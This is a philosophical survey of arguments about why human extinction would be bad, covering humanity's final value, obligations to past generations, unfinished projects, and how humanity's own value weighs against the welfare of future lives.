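Finneron-Burns sees a problem with Frick's claim that we can cherish a thing without wanting more instances of it. She asks what would count as an instance. There can't be more instances of humanity, because even people living separately on different planets would together make up one humanity. There can be more individual humans, but if valuing humans doesn't commit us to creating more of them, we could value them properly and still let humanity die out. Frick has told her that he doesn't intend this implication.

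Her own comparison with a forest suggests how Frick could avoid it. We would want new people, like new trees, because the whole can't last without them. It does follow that our reason to have another generation is humanity's sake, not the sake of the people we create. Frick can accept this, since he also defends the procreation asymmetry and so denies that a person's future happiness is a reason to create her.

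The asymmetry also creates a problem for Frick's argument, to which Mogensen applies the problem of greedy neutrality. The vast number of new lives that survival would bring might cancel out the good of humanity's continued existence, making survival no better overall than extinction.

Frick could reply that his argument doesn't depend on survival making the world better. On his view, we respond properly to humanity's value by caring whether humanity continues, and we might have a reason to do that however the outcomes rank. If the good of humanity's lasting counts in the ranking, as in Mogensen's answer to Cohen, neutral lives can cancel it out. Leaving it out of the ranking avoids this problem, but then Frick has not shown that extinction would be a worse outcome than survival.

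### Species, achievements and capacities

Frick's first premise is that humanity is valuable because of what it can do. He could instead have appealed to its being a species or to its achievements.

Frick notes that the philosopher Holmes Rolston defends the intrinsic value of species, including ours. If being a species is enough to have final value, then the dodo had it too, and we would have the same reason to regret our own extinction as that of any other species. Frick's argument is meant to explain something more specific. Finneron-Burns thinks most people would consider human extinction uniquely bad because of the attributes that would vanish with us, not because *Homo sapiens* is inherently better.

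Perfectionists value excellence in the arts, the sciences, politics or sport. If humanity is valuable because of its achievements, it isn't obvious that we should want it to last as long as possible. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Mogensen discusses, finds it implausible that we should simply add achievements together. The film director Francis Ford Coppola made *The Godfather*, its sequel, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now* between 1972 and 1979. Mogensen suggests that Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement overall if he had retired in 1980, because his later films, though achievements, fall well below the standard he had set. If something like an average is the right measure, a long and comfortable decline could make human history as a whole less excellent than a shorter one.

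There may be reasons to expect a decline. Hurka suggests that the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is the most valuable, and that the value of repetitions gradually falls to nothing. Unless the supply of possible achievements is very large, a humanity that lived long enough would use up the best of them. Parfit's perfectionists avoid part of this problem because they care most about the highest achievements, which later mediocrity can't lower. But once humanity had passed its peak, its survival would add nothing to what they care about most.

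The example of Coppola also shows what we miss if we base humanity's value on its achievements. Even if his career should have ended in 1980, nobody thinks he should have died then. We value him apart from his films, and someone who cherished humanity could likewise value it apart from its works. A view based on capacities can account for this, because a generation that produces no great art still has the capacity for it, just as a pianist keeps her ability when she isn't playing.

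### Rational activity, utopia and dystopia

On a view close to Frick's, the value lies in people using their capacity for reason, and postponing extinction matters because it keeps rational activity going. Owen Clifton examines this view in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* (2025) as an alternative to the utilitarian view that we should postpone extinction when this maximises the net sum of happiness.

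Clifton describes two objections to the utilitarian view. One is the familiar claim that we have reason to make people happy but not to make happy people. The other concerns the kind of future we would lose. Most of us think it would be terrible to lose a utopia but not a dystopia. But the dystopia may contain more happiness. Suppose the utopia has ten billion people with a welfare of 90 each, for a total of 900 billion. The dystopia has a trillion people, whose rulers keep them at a welfare of 1 each, for a total of 1,000 billion. For a utilitarian, extinction would be a greater loss if it prevented the dystopia than if it prevented the utopia.

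Clifton expected rational activity to fare better, but he concludes with regret that it faces similar objections that are harder to answer. We have reason to make people rational, for instance by teaching children to think or curing an illness that clouds the mind. It doesn't follow that we have reason to create people so that there will be more rational beings.

The contrast between utopia and dystopia is a problem for this view too. People in a dystopia can reason as well as anyone. They plan how to find food and avoid the police, while officials plan how to catch them. If more rational activity is better, a trillion such people may matter more than ten billion people in utopia. If we only want some rational activity to continue, either future will do, and we can't explain why one would be a terrible loss and the other wouldn't.

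The objection about making rational people has less force against Frick, because he doesn't treat reason as something to produce in greater quantities. He still needs to explain the difference between utopia and dystopia, since humanity has the same capacities in both. He answers that humanity's value gives us a reason to want it to survive in a flourishing state, and that very bad lives could defeat or cancel this reason. That gives the right result, but it distinguishes the two futures by flourishing, which is not one of the capacities that made humanity valuable. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that on any view of this kind, a limit on how much bad welfare humanity's own value could make up for would be arbitrary.

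### A second species with our capacities

Suppose astronomers discover that a species on a distant planet has language, science, art and morality much like ours. If these capacities give humanity final value, they must give the other species the same value.

Frick describes humanity's capacities as unique, but the discovery would show that they are not. If their value depended entirely on being unique, humanity would have lost its value when the other species evolved, even though nothing about us had changed. That is hard to believe, and it is more plausible that rarity only adds some value. Finneron-Burns suggests that the Great Sphinx of Giza may be so valuable partly because there is only one, but a second Sphinx would hardly make the first worthless.

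A conservative values humanity as the particular thing it is, and so would consider our extinction a loss even if the other species survived. It might not be a loss if all we wanted was for the universe to contain art, science and moral thought, since the other species would supply them. But humanity's capacities can explain why it is valuable without being the only thing we care about. Someone who admires a statue for its grace doesn't think it would be all right to smash it because an equally graceful one stands in another city. The other species' extinction would also be a loss, even if we survived.

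Frick's argument doesn't, however, give us a reason to favour ourselves. If a disaster threatened both species and someone could save only one, particular valuing would give equal reason to save either. If we still think that human beings should save humanity, we must be relying on personal valuing, which depends on humanity's being ours.

### A humanity without its capacities

Finneron-Burns's Stupid Virus, which leaves *Homo sapiens* alive but unable to reason, raises the opposite problem. On Frick's view, humanity would then have lost the capacities that gave it its special value. There might still be good reasons to care for the infected people, and perhaps a reason to conserve them as an animal species. Finneron-Burns similarly says that people who care about human achievement should not consider the Stupid Virus any better than extinction.

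I would be too quick to write off the survivors, though, if their descendants might recover.

If humanity lost the power of speech but its children might one day regain it, the species could still be worth keeping for its capacities, just as a damaged painting is worth keeping if a restorer can repair it. The loss would have to be permanent to clearly remove this reason for keeping humanity.

The loss could also happen slowly. In H. G. Wells's novel *The Time Machine*, a traveller to the year 802,701 meets the Eloi, human beings who have become small and dim because life made few demands on them. Mogensen uses them to test what Hurka calls narrow perfectionism, on which the good consists in fully developing the capacities that are central to human nature. If evolution takes those capacities away, human nature itself has changed, and the Eloi aren't failing to develop theirs. Narrow perfectionism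 therefore seems to imply that there is nothing to regret, which Mogensen finds hard to believe. Frick's view can explain the regret, because something with final value has been lost. It is less clear what the Eloi should do on Frick's view, and Nebel's criticism of conservatism shows why.

### Nebel's criticism

Nebel shares the intuition that we should often keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with a better one, but he doubts Cohen's explanation. On Cohen's view, as Nebel states it, we have reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable for more than its effects. Cohen's reason is that we should care about valuable things, not merely about the value they contain. Nebel agrees but denies that this is enough to rule out replacement.

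Suppose you own a dress that you value because it belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it while acquiring another of her dresses that is equally valuable in the same way. You needn't have treated either dress as a mere container of value. Yet Nebel finds it far from obvious that you have more to regret than if both dresses had been merely useful. Frick's second premise has a similar gap, because even if humanity is valuable for its own sake, we need to know why respecting its value involves wanting it to continue.

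Some valuable things don't seem worth preserving. We may be sorry when the rain washes away a chalk drawing on the pavement, but we have no reason to make it last as long as possible. If you are enjoying a pleasant sensation, you have no reason to hold on to it when you could have a more pleasant one. Cohen answers that it is in the nature of some things, such as bonfires and shooting stars, to disappear, but Nebel thinks that we would have no reason to preserve such things forever even if we could. If we let a chalk drawing go because a permanent one would be less valuable, we are letting it go for the sake of its value, which is the attitude that Cohen criticises.

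Frick's reply, which he credits to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, is that things such as persons, species and languages can survive for a long time if we look after them, and we respond to their value by cherishing them. Concerts and sensory experiences are essentially fleeting, and the right response may be to savour them. This distinction accounts well for pleasures and puts humanity among the things to cherish. The chalk drawing is harder to account for, because it could last for centuries under glass. To explain why we should let it fade, Frick would have to appeal to more than its ability to survive.

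Nebel's other objection is that Cohen's principle gives us no reason to restore what has been lost. Nebel imagines that All Souls, an Oxford college and one of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving, starts to admit undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. If we could reverse the changes the next day, Cohen would surely want us to. But if the new All Souls has some value of its own, his principle gives us a reason to keep it as it is rather than bring back the old one. Similarly, if the Eloi are charming enough to have some final value, a principle about existing things favours keeping them as they are, even if a cure could restore their ancestors' minds.

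A conservative could add a separate principle in favour of restoring what we have lost, or insist that the reason to preserve valuable things needs no further explanation. Nebel doesn't regard his objections as decisive, but he thinks we should prefer a view that avoids them.

He considers one from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, on which we have reason to preserve valuable things that we ourselves value. We grow attached to things over time, so the fellows of All Souls could remain loyal to the old college and feel nothing for the new one. But this makes our reasons depend too much on our attitudes. Nebel doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, but he thinks it would still be wrong to let them disappear if he could easily save them. He also thinks we have reason to preserve a great work of art that nobody appreciates, or a distant planet that nobody has seen. If everyone stopped caring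 about humanity's future, a view based only on our attachments could no longer explain why we should preserve it, but Frick's could.

### Whether survival is good for humanity

Nebel proposes that we have reason to preserve a thing if it is worth caring about for its own sake and its survival would be good for it. Destroying the old statue and replacing it with a finer one harms the old statue without benefiting the new one, on the widely held assumption that nothing can be better off for having come into existence.

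This also handles the difficult cases. It may be good for a chalk drawing to last only as long as the artist intended. A pleasure is good for the person who feels it, but it has no good of its own for us to care about. We can have reason to restore the old All Souls if returning would be good for it, particularly if the new version is less worth caring about.

The proposal applies to extinction only if survival is good for humanity itself, and not only for its members. Humanity could end painlessly and voluntarily without leaving anyone worse off, so if such an end is bad for anything, it must be bad for humanity as a whole. Nebel is sympathetic to the idea that things other than sentient beings can fare well or badly. He thinks, for example, that bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem. But he admits that people can reasonably hold that only sentient beings have a good of their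 own. If they are right, his principle would give us reason to save people's lives but no reason to make sure that another generation follows them.

Even if humanity has a good of its own, lasting longer may not be good for it. Nebel thinks that a friendship goes better if it continues, but that a song doesn't benefit from continuing past its proper end. Frick's argument needs humanity to be more like the friendship. That seems plausible while humanity is doing well, since nobody composed humanity and it has no set ending.

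## Reasons that depend on our ties to past and future people

Frick's argument gives anyone who recognises humanity's value a reason to want it to last. Other reasons depend on who we are and when we live. We hope later people will carry on what we have started, and we have benefited from sacrifices earlier people made. Philosophers call reasons partial if they come from special relationships like these, and impartial if they would also apply to an observer without such ties.

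### Depending on people we will never meet

In his book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler argues that much of what we value now depends on other people living after us. He considers two scenarios in which nobody will. In the doomsday scenario, you live a normal lifespan but know that the world will end soon after your death. In the infertility scenario, which P. D. James explored in her novel *The Children of Men*, nobody can have children, so humanity will end with the people already alive. Scheffler expects that most of us would despair in either case, even though our own lives would be no shorter.

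Some of this despair is easy to explain. A researcher has little reason to work on a treatment that will take sixty years to develop if there will be no patients by then. But Scheffler thinks ordinary activities would suffer too, because the value many of us find in them depends on people in the future valuing similar things. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the book, quotes his conclusion that in one specific sense our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race. We care about our work and our friends even though we know we will die, but Scheffler thinks this would be much harder if everyone else were about to disappear as well.

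People might react this way without good reason. It isn't obvious why a conversation with a friend should matter less because nobody will be having conversations in 200 years. The case is stronger for projects that depend on later people. In *On becoming extinct* (2002), the philosopher James Lenman compares our dismay at the thought of imminent extinction to the feelings of people who planned to have children and then discover that they can't. Infertility can frustrate some of a person's most cherished hopes. Imminent extinction would do this to a whole generation, because many of the movements and enterprises we are committed to can fully succeed only if later people continue them.

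It matters whether the loss comes from humanity having no future or only from people believing it has none. Suppose a lexicographer starts a dictionary that will take three generations to finish, and an asteroid that nobody has noticed will wipe out humanity the year after she dies. She never despairs, but her project still fails. If that failure makes her life go worse, extinction can harm people who never learn of it.

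If our lives have value only because later people will carry on our projects, and the same is true of theirs, then the last generation's loss of value seems to deprive every earlier generation of value too. The philosopher Mark Johnston titled his review of Scheffler *Is Life a Ponzi Scheme?* In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield avoids the problem by assuming that our projects need to continue only for a substantial but finite time after we die. If people gave up philosophy shortly after Handfield's death, that would threaten his work much more than Plato's. He therefore uses "last generation" to mean everyone who would lose significant value because of a particular extinction, which may include several generations in the ordinary sense.

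### Why the date should matter

Whatever we do, humanity will eventually go extinct, because the stars will burn out and leave too little energy for life. Whenever that happens, some generation will have to watch its projects end too soon. Lenman concludes that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference when these evils occur. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds this convincing.

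Lenman denies that humanity has a life story in the way a person does, so he rejects the reply that humanity is still young and that dying young is worse than dying old. Our own time will seem to have been humanity's childhood if human beings go on for countless millennia, but its old age if we disappear tomorrow. Lenman thinks that calling humanity young only means that its end is a long way off, unless history has some goal that it would be tragic not to reach.

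Handfield supports Lenman by comparing two histories. In one, a population the size of New York's lives for a short time. In the other, a population the size of the English town of Swindon's lasts far longer. Each life in the first history has a counterpart in the second that is neither better nor worse, so the only relevant difference is how widely the lives are spread through time. Frick thought such a comparison favoured the longer history. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either, although he finds it plausible that a longer individual life is better even if it contains no more good things.

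Even if Handfield is right, an earlier extinction could still be worse, because it would normally mean that fewer people ever live. His two histories avoid this issue because they contain the same number of lives. It is usually better to die at eighty than at twenty because of what the extra sixty years contain, and a total utilitarian can likewise say that a later extinction is better because of the additional good lives. Lenman's challenge is therefore most serious for people who deny that additional good lives make the world better and want another explanation of why extinction is bad.

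Handfield finds a partial answer even for them. Suppose the present generation would be the last, but it could have one more generation follow it. This would benefit the people already alive, because somebody would continue their projects. Being last would not make the new generation worse off, because otherwise it would not have existed. So in every possible history, the last generation has a reason to postpone the end, and there is no matching reason against doing so. Handfield calls these reasons partial for convenience, but he notes that a benevolent outsider would also want the last generation's projects to succeed, though the people whose projects they are have more reason to care.

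### When one more generation would be a mistake

Handfield uses a simple model to show how this reason could lead us astray. He divides humanity's history into generations that do not overlap and writes the wellbeing of generation *i* as

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n),

where *n* is the number of generations there will ever be. The private goods, *p*, are those that a generation produces and enjoys within its own time. The shared goods, *s*, come from later generations taking part in its projects, so they depend on how many later generations there are and on what those generations do. Both can be negative. A generation in constant physical pain has negative private goods. If our descendants committed vicious injustices or destroyed the greatest works of art we left them, our shared goods might be negative too.

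Suppose the present generation is the tenth and its private goods are worth 50. If it is the last, it has no shared goods, and its wellbeing is 50. If an eleventh generation follows, it will continue enough of the tenth's projects to add 20 to the tenth's wellbeing. But conditions on Earth have become so harsh that the eleventh generation's private goods will be worth −40, and its people will have lives that are not worth living. A twelfth generation would be even worse off, with private goods worth −60, but it would add 20 to the eleventh's wellbeing and another 5 to the tenth's.

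| History ends with | Tenth generation | Eleventh generation | Twelfth generation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tenth | 50 | never exists | never exists | 50 |
| the eleventh | 70 | −40 | never exists | 30 |
| the twelfth | 75 | −20 | −60 | −5 |

Each generation does better if another one follows it. The tenth gains 20 by creating the eleventh, and the eleventh then gains 20 by creating the twelfth, but total wellbeing falls each time. Handfield relies on a principle he calls "Better-without", and doesn't assume that we can simply add up the wellbeing of different generations. The principle holds that if everyone in a population would be below some sufficiently low level of wellbeing, it is better for that population not to exist. The tenth generation therefore has a strong partial reason to have children and an impartial reason not to, which Handfield calls a tragic conflict.

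The new lives have to be very bad for the sum to fall. If the eleventh generation's private goods were only −10, the sum would rise from 50 to 60, because the benefit to the tenth generation would outweigh the badness of the new lives. A total utilitarian would then approve of creating people with lives not worth living for the sake of people who are already well off. Many of us would object. Handfield leaves open whether creating such people harms them, but points out that if it does, and we may not harm innocent people to benefit ourselves, extinction might be morally compulsory.

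The opposite conflict is also possible. Our descendants might live happily in ways we found so hateful that we would prefer to have no descendants. Handfield thinks this is less likely, because cultures rarely change that abruptly. If every future generation were this alien to us, our own culture would arguably have ended already.

Handfield considers the tragic conflict almost certain to arise if humanity lives long enough. Ten or twenty miserable generations would not be enough to justify ending humanity, since happier generations might follow and make up for them. For the same reason, he doesn't think that climate change or the danger of nuclear war gives us grounds to end humanity now. But in about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant, and the Earth will be too hot for life well before then. Any other star that people settled around would eventually burn out too, and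 in the very long run the whole universe will run short of usable energy. At some point, then, all the lives still to come would be wretched. A conservative attachment to humanity would still count against ending it, but Handfield expects the growing reasons to end it to outweigh that attachment. He also expects the people alive at the time to have trouble admitting this, because so much of what they care about will depend on having successors.

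The prediction is less certain than the physics. The conflict arises only if conditions are bad enough to make life not worth living but still leave people able to carry on their parents' projects. People who are struggling to breathe and find food may have no time for mathematics or music. In the example, if harsh conditions reduced what the eleventh generation could contribute from 20 to nothing, the tenth would gain nothing by creating it, so its own partial and impartial reasons would agree.

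### Who could complain about extinction

Lenman and Handfield both treat the frustration of people's projects as part of what makes extinction bad. Whether it would be wrong to cause or allow extinction is a separate question. According to Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if every set of principles that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Objections must come from individuals and concern what the act would do to them, so nobody can object just because the world would contain less value.

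In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological traumas. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two, because people who are never born cannot object to anything and the loss of civilisation counts only through its effects on someone.

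This allows for some of Scheffler's concerns, since despair at having no successors can be a psychological trauma. It is less clear what a contractualist should say about the lexicographer, whose project fails without causing her any distress. She might have a complaint if the failure makes her life worse, but the complaint would not be about suffering, death or trauma.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to how Finneron-Burns and Frick both disregard merely possible people. They argue that contractualists can accept that being brought into existence with a good life can benefit someone. Such benefits might then count in contractualist reasoning, though it would still be hard to say who could complain if we failed to provide them.

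### What we owe to people who made sacrifices

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), argue that we would wrong the dead if we all freely decided to have no more children, even if we lived comfortably to the end and no living person seemed to have a complaint. Many of our forebears gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of later generations, and ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

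They base the argument on an example. Jeff is very ill and needs a liver transplant. Michael, a stranger with no duty to help, gives him part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would say that Jeff has wronged Michael by squandering what Michael gave him. Kaczmarek and Beard draw a general principle from this. If someone makes a great sacrifice beyond her duty, reasonably expecting it to let another person achieve a greater good, the beneficiary wrongs her by failing to promote that good.

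Finneron-Burns makes two main criticisms of Kaczmarek and Beard's argument in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). The first is that realising the benefits of a sacrifice can mean different things, and how persuasive the argument is depends on which meaning we choose. The second is that Kaczmarek and Beard assume without support that people can benefit from being brought into existence, and that these benefits matter.

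In their reply, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard discuss her example of giving her neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will set up a college fund for their children. The neighbours spend it on a new kitchen instead. She denies that they have betrayed her trust, because they never agreed to use the money as she wished, and we certainly never made an agreement with our ancestors. Kaczmarek and Beard think that the neighbours do betray her trust, but may be justified in doing so. They mean trust as an expectation that people will respond to the moral reasons a sacrifice creates, which doesn't require an agreement. They also think that a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, rather than simply being worthwhile or not, and that whether we must make it so depends partly on how much we would have to give up.

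Kaczmarek and Beard answer the charge about existence by arguing that something can be good for a person without being better for her than the alternative. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disobeyed orders during a false alarm and may have prevented a nuclear war. Many people alive today would never have been born if that war had happened, so they aren't better off than they would otherwise have been, but it still makes sense for them to be grateful to him. Kaczmarek and Beard also point out that we readily say it is bad for someone to come into a miserable existence, and it would be odd to deny that coming into a good one can be good. The duty they defend is to the people who made sacrifices so that those lives would be possible, and they don't claim that the good of existing gives us a duty to create people for their own sake. The people owed this duty include those working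 to protect the future now, who could be wronged if humanity later threw that future away.

This is a good answer to the charge of begging the question, but the limits on sacrifice weaken the conclusion in the case that prompted the argument. Kaczmarek and Beard say that we can't oblige anyone to accept a greater sacrifice than her benefactor made, and that our obligations to the past should be broadly in line with our long-term interests to be decisive. If nobody wants children, humanity can survive only if many people bear and raise them anyway. This may not be too great a sacrifice compared with dying in a war, but it could seriously conflict with their interests and their idea of a good life. They might wrong their forebears by refusing and still be justified, just as the neighbours are justified in building their kitchen.

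The argument from our forebears' sacrifices also depends on what those sacrifices were for. Someone who died fighting slavery did so to free particular people and their descendants, and those people have already benefited, even if humanity ends next century. Kaczmarek and Beard can reply that the sacrifice would be worth more if its benefits continued. But if that is enough to create a duty, no generation can finish fulfilling it, and we would have to decide every case by the limits on how much a generation must sacrifice.

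### Projects that are not finished

One can appeal to history without claiming that we have duties to past people. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, is sceptical of such duties but develops an idea first proposed by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Bennett felt that human history had been an exciting story, with unfinished long-term endeavours, and that it would be a shame if it stopped soon. He treated this as a personal preference, but Knutzen thinks it may point to a reason that others should accept too.

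Knutzen distinguishes two kinds of value that a cultural activity can have. An activity has perpetuation-value if it is good for the activity to continue, and progress-value if it has a goal that it is good to reach or approach. The goal of science is to understand nature systematically, and each generation can get closer to it. Art doesn't seem to have a goal of this kind. After visiting the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly remarked that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. We can want people to keep making art even if it has no goal for them to reach.

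Scheffler mostly appeals to perpetuation-value, since he thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. A future in which people preserved what we care about but never improved on it would satisfy most of his concern. Knutzen thinks that future would lack something important even if everyone in it had a good life. For example, Knutzen thinks it would be meaningful for humanity to discover a unified theory of the physical forces even if the discovery made nobody better off.

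The view also suggests an answer to Lenman, who denied that history has a natural pattern that an early end could spoil. Knutzen agrees that history has no built-in purpose, but people have given it some structure by starting projects with goals. In a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, the early runners share in the victory even though they never see it. Even someone who never ran can see that it matters whether the race stops before the finish. If human science is similar, extinction before we understand much of nature is worse than extinction afterward, even from an impersonal standpoint.

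Only some unfinished tasks give us a reason to continue. Knutzen argues that the need for a just world is a reason to make institutions just if humanity survives, but not a reason for it to survive. We should make sure nobody goes hungry, but it would be strange to keep humanity going so that we could feed people. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, by contrast, might be a reason to keep going. Parfit's second group of supporters, who included progress towards a just world among the goods that extinction would prevent, would presumably disagree with Knutzen about justice. If people regard justice as a great achievement and not only as a requirement on how we treat each other, it seems as good a candidate for a reason to continue as science.

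A harder objection concerns projects that do nobody any good. Knutzen imagines people forming a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, although nobody will ever see it from there and the participants gain nothing from it. This seems pointless, and so might scientific progress that improved no one's life. Knutzen replies that science, unlike the lights, is organised around something people have good reason to value and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part. This reply is persuasive as long as somebody understands the results, but it also makes it harder to separate the value of progress completely from its value to people.

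Since progress-value depends on having a goal, it would give us no reason to go on once humanity had finished everything worth finishing. It also would have given our ancestors no reason to survive if they had never started such projects. Knutzen accepts both implications and offers the view as only part of the explanation of why extinction would be bad. Knutzen doesn't say how much welfare we should be willing to give up for the sake of progress, so it is unclear how much of the explanation the view provides.

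### Heirs who are not human

Suppose humanity dies out but leaves non-human heirs who learn from us, value much of what we value, and carry on our science and institutions. Most of the reasons that depend on having successors would then no longer count against our extinction.

Handfield says explicitly that shared goods depend on cultural continuity, not on belonging to the same biological species. If aliens in a remote part of the universe made the discoveries we had hoped our descendants would make, this would not improve our wellbeing, because the aliens would have no connection with us. Non-human heirs who had learned from us would have that connection, so in the earlier example they could give the tenth generation its extra 20 units just as well as human children could. Scheffler writes about the survival of the human race, but if we depend on future people because they will value similar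 things, non-human heirs who valued those things could meet most of that need.

Lenman's comparison with infertility suggests that they could not replace human descendants. Some couples who can't conceive adopt a child and find that this gives them what they had hoped for, but others wanted a child of their own and still feel the loss. Similarly, people who hoped for human descendants would have a reason to regret our extinction even if their work continued. Finneron-Burns appealed to a similar feeling of kinship when she included human bodies in her definition of humanity.

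The two appeals to history would lose much of their force if our heirs were not human. Kaczmarek and Beard ask us to make past sacrifices as worthwhile as we can, not to carry out our forebears' exact wishes. If the heirs could live good lives because of those sacrifices, much of the benefit would continue. Knutzen writes of future human beings taking up the baton, but the view doesn't depend on which particular people do so, and the goal of understanding nature doesn't seem to require that they be human. It does seem to require that the heirs understand what they discover, since a store of correct theories that nobody grasped would be no better than the unseen lights.

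The complaints that Finneron-Burns accepted in 2017 would still apply. If a plague killed every human being, the victims would suffer and die no matter how well their heirs carried on. Even if the change came slowly and peacefully, the last human beings might find it painful to watch their kind disappear.

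## Weighing humanity's own value against the welfare of future lives

People who value humanity for its own sake usually care about the welfare of future people too. Frick, for example, allows that very bad lives could defeat our reason to keep humanity going. The two values can therefore conflict, and Fanciullo argues that we have no principled way to settle the conflict.

Fanciullo contrasts two kinds of view. On the welfare aggregation view, humanity's survival is good only because of the number and quality of the lives people would go on to live. Additional value views also count something else, such as humanity's final value or the value of making past sacrifices worthwhile. He admits that additional value views are more attractive at first, because the welfare aggregation view seems to treat future people as mere containers of welfare.

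### One life at a time

Fanciullo compares several futures with extinction. To keep early deaths out of the comparison, he imagines humanity dying out around 2200, as a last generation lives out its days. In the first future, people go on being born indefinitely, but they are all miserable and there is no chance that their lives will improve. He thinks extinction is clearly better. Defenders of additional value can agree, since humanity would need an enormous value of its own to make up for misery in every generation.

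In the second future, every life is barely not worth living. Fanciullo expects defenders of additional value to prefer extinction here too, although he admits he is guessing. In the third future, every life is barely worth living, and he expects almost everyone to prefer survival. The exceptions are critical-level utilitarians, who think such lives make the world worse.

We can start with the third future and, one life at a time, make each life slightly worse, so that it is barely not worth living. Eventually every life is like those in the second future. At some point in this process, survival must stop being better than extinction. On the welfare aggregation view, this happens when total welfare reaches zero. If humanity has value of its own, it should happen later, when total welfare is negative.

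An example with ten lives is enough to show the problem. Each life is worth either 1 or −1, and extinction is worth 0. The last two columns add humanity's own value to the total welfare.

| Lives worth 1 | Lives worth −1 | Total welfare | If humanity's own value is 3 | If it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | −4 | −1 | 1 |
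| 2 | 8 | −6 | −3 | −1 |
| 0 | 10 | −10 | −7 | −5 |

If humanity's own value is 3, survival is better than extinction when the future lives' total welfare is −2, but not when it is −4. If humanity's own value is 5, survival is still better at −4, but not at −6. A value above 10 would make survival better even when none of the ten lives is worth living. Fanciullo expects defenders to reject that result, which leaves any value between 0 and 10 open to them.

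It is hard to see what could determine how much humanity's own value weighs against the welfare of future lives. Frick lists the capacities that make humanity valuable, but the list gives no way to measure that value. Comparing humanity with other things of final value doesn't help much, because we are no better at saying how many bad lives it would be worth accepting to save a language. We could decide how bad the future would have to be before we preferred extinction, and infer humanity's value from that. This might give us a rough range, but it would only restate our judgements about these cases and couldn't help us make them.

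We would also have to decide whether humanity's own value is a fixed amount or grows the longer humanity lasts. Suppose the total welfare of the people living in each century is −2. If humanity's own value is fixed at 3, the overall value is 1 after one century and −1 after two, so humanity is worth keeping for one century but not for two. If humanity's existence is worth 3 in every century, each century adds 1, and the longer humanity lasts, the better. Someone who thinks it matters how long humanity lasts presumably believes that its value grows with time. A fixed value would make little difference in Fanciullo's indefinitely long futures, where even a slightly negative total welfare in each century would eventually outweigh it.

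### Making the value conditional

Defenders could say that humanity has value of its own only if the total welfare of future people isn't negative. This fits much of what they have written. Scheffler, for instance, has argued that we have reason to extend the chain of generations "under conditions conducive to human flourishing". Survival would then be worse than extinction whenever total welfare was negative. In the example, with humanity's own value at 3, five good lives and five bad ones would be worth 3 in all, but four good lives and six bad ones would be worth −2, because humanity would then have no value of its own to add.

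Fanciullo objects that humanity's own value would then almost never change the verdict on extinction. It would decide the matter against extinction only if total welfare were exactly zero, since in every other case welfare alone would give the same answer. He thinks defenders of this value had in mind something worth more than the difference between a life with welfare slightly above zero and one slightly below.

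The objection is right about which futures are better than extinction, but it doesn't account for how much better they are. Suppose ten lives have a total welfare of 2, and humanity's own value, when it has any, is 1,000. Extinction would then lose 2 units of value on the welfare aggregation view and 1,002 on the conditional view. Extinction would be worse on both views, but they could have very different implications for how much people today should sacrifice to prevent it.

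A large conditional value has the strange consequence that, when total welfare is at the threshold, making one life slightly worse would eliminate the whole 1,000. Defenders could avoid this by having humanity's own value grow gradually from nothing as total welfare rises above zero. Their choice of how fast it grows might be arbitrary, but it wouldn't affect whether survival was better than extinction.

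Fanciullo has since given conditional views more credit. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he distinguishes them from outright value views, which don't make humanity's additional value depend on such a condition. He concludes that recent attacks on additional value views are a problem for outright views, but that many conditional views avoid them entirely. The many possible conditions each have advantages and drawbacks, and he thinks conditional views still face a challenge.

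They should explain why the condition holds. This is fairly easy for Kaczmarek and Beard. If our forebears made sacrifices so that later people could live well, then producing later people whose lives aren't worth living doesn't make those sacrifices worthwhile. Frick has a harder task, because miserable people, like those in Clifton's dystopia, would still have the capacities that give humanity its value.

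Mogensen asks whether Cohen's conservatism could favour humanity's survival even in futures with so much suffering that total utilitarians would prefer extinction. He accepts that any plausible view would favour extinction if enough future lives were horrible, so his question is about less extreme cases. Even in those cases, he doubts that a conservative could favour survival, because the conservative bias Cohen defends covers only things that are valuable on the whole, and Mogensen takes this much suffering as strong evidence that humanity isn't.

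How strong the evidence is depends on what causes the suffering. Future people's misery counts against humanity if they cause it by tormenting one another, but it is not evidence about humanity's worth if the cause is a Sun that has grown too hot, as in the distant future that Handfield describes. A kind person is no less worth caring about when she is in pain. We might still think it better for humanity to end, but only because the suffering outweighed humanity's value, and to judge that we would need to know how great that value was.

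### Imprecise equality

Fanciullo also considers whether defenders could avoid choosing a precise number by appealing to Parfit's idea of imprecise equality. Parfit asked whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Plausibly, neither was, but they weren't exactly equal either. If they had been, one more good paper would have made Einstein the greater genius, and it seems wrong that so little could settle the matter. Parfit calls them imprecisely equal. Two things are imprecisely equal if neither is better than the other, but a third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. Scientists and composers can still be compared, since Einstein was clearly a greater genius than many poor composers.

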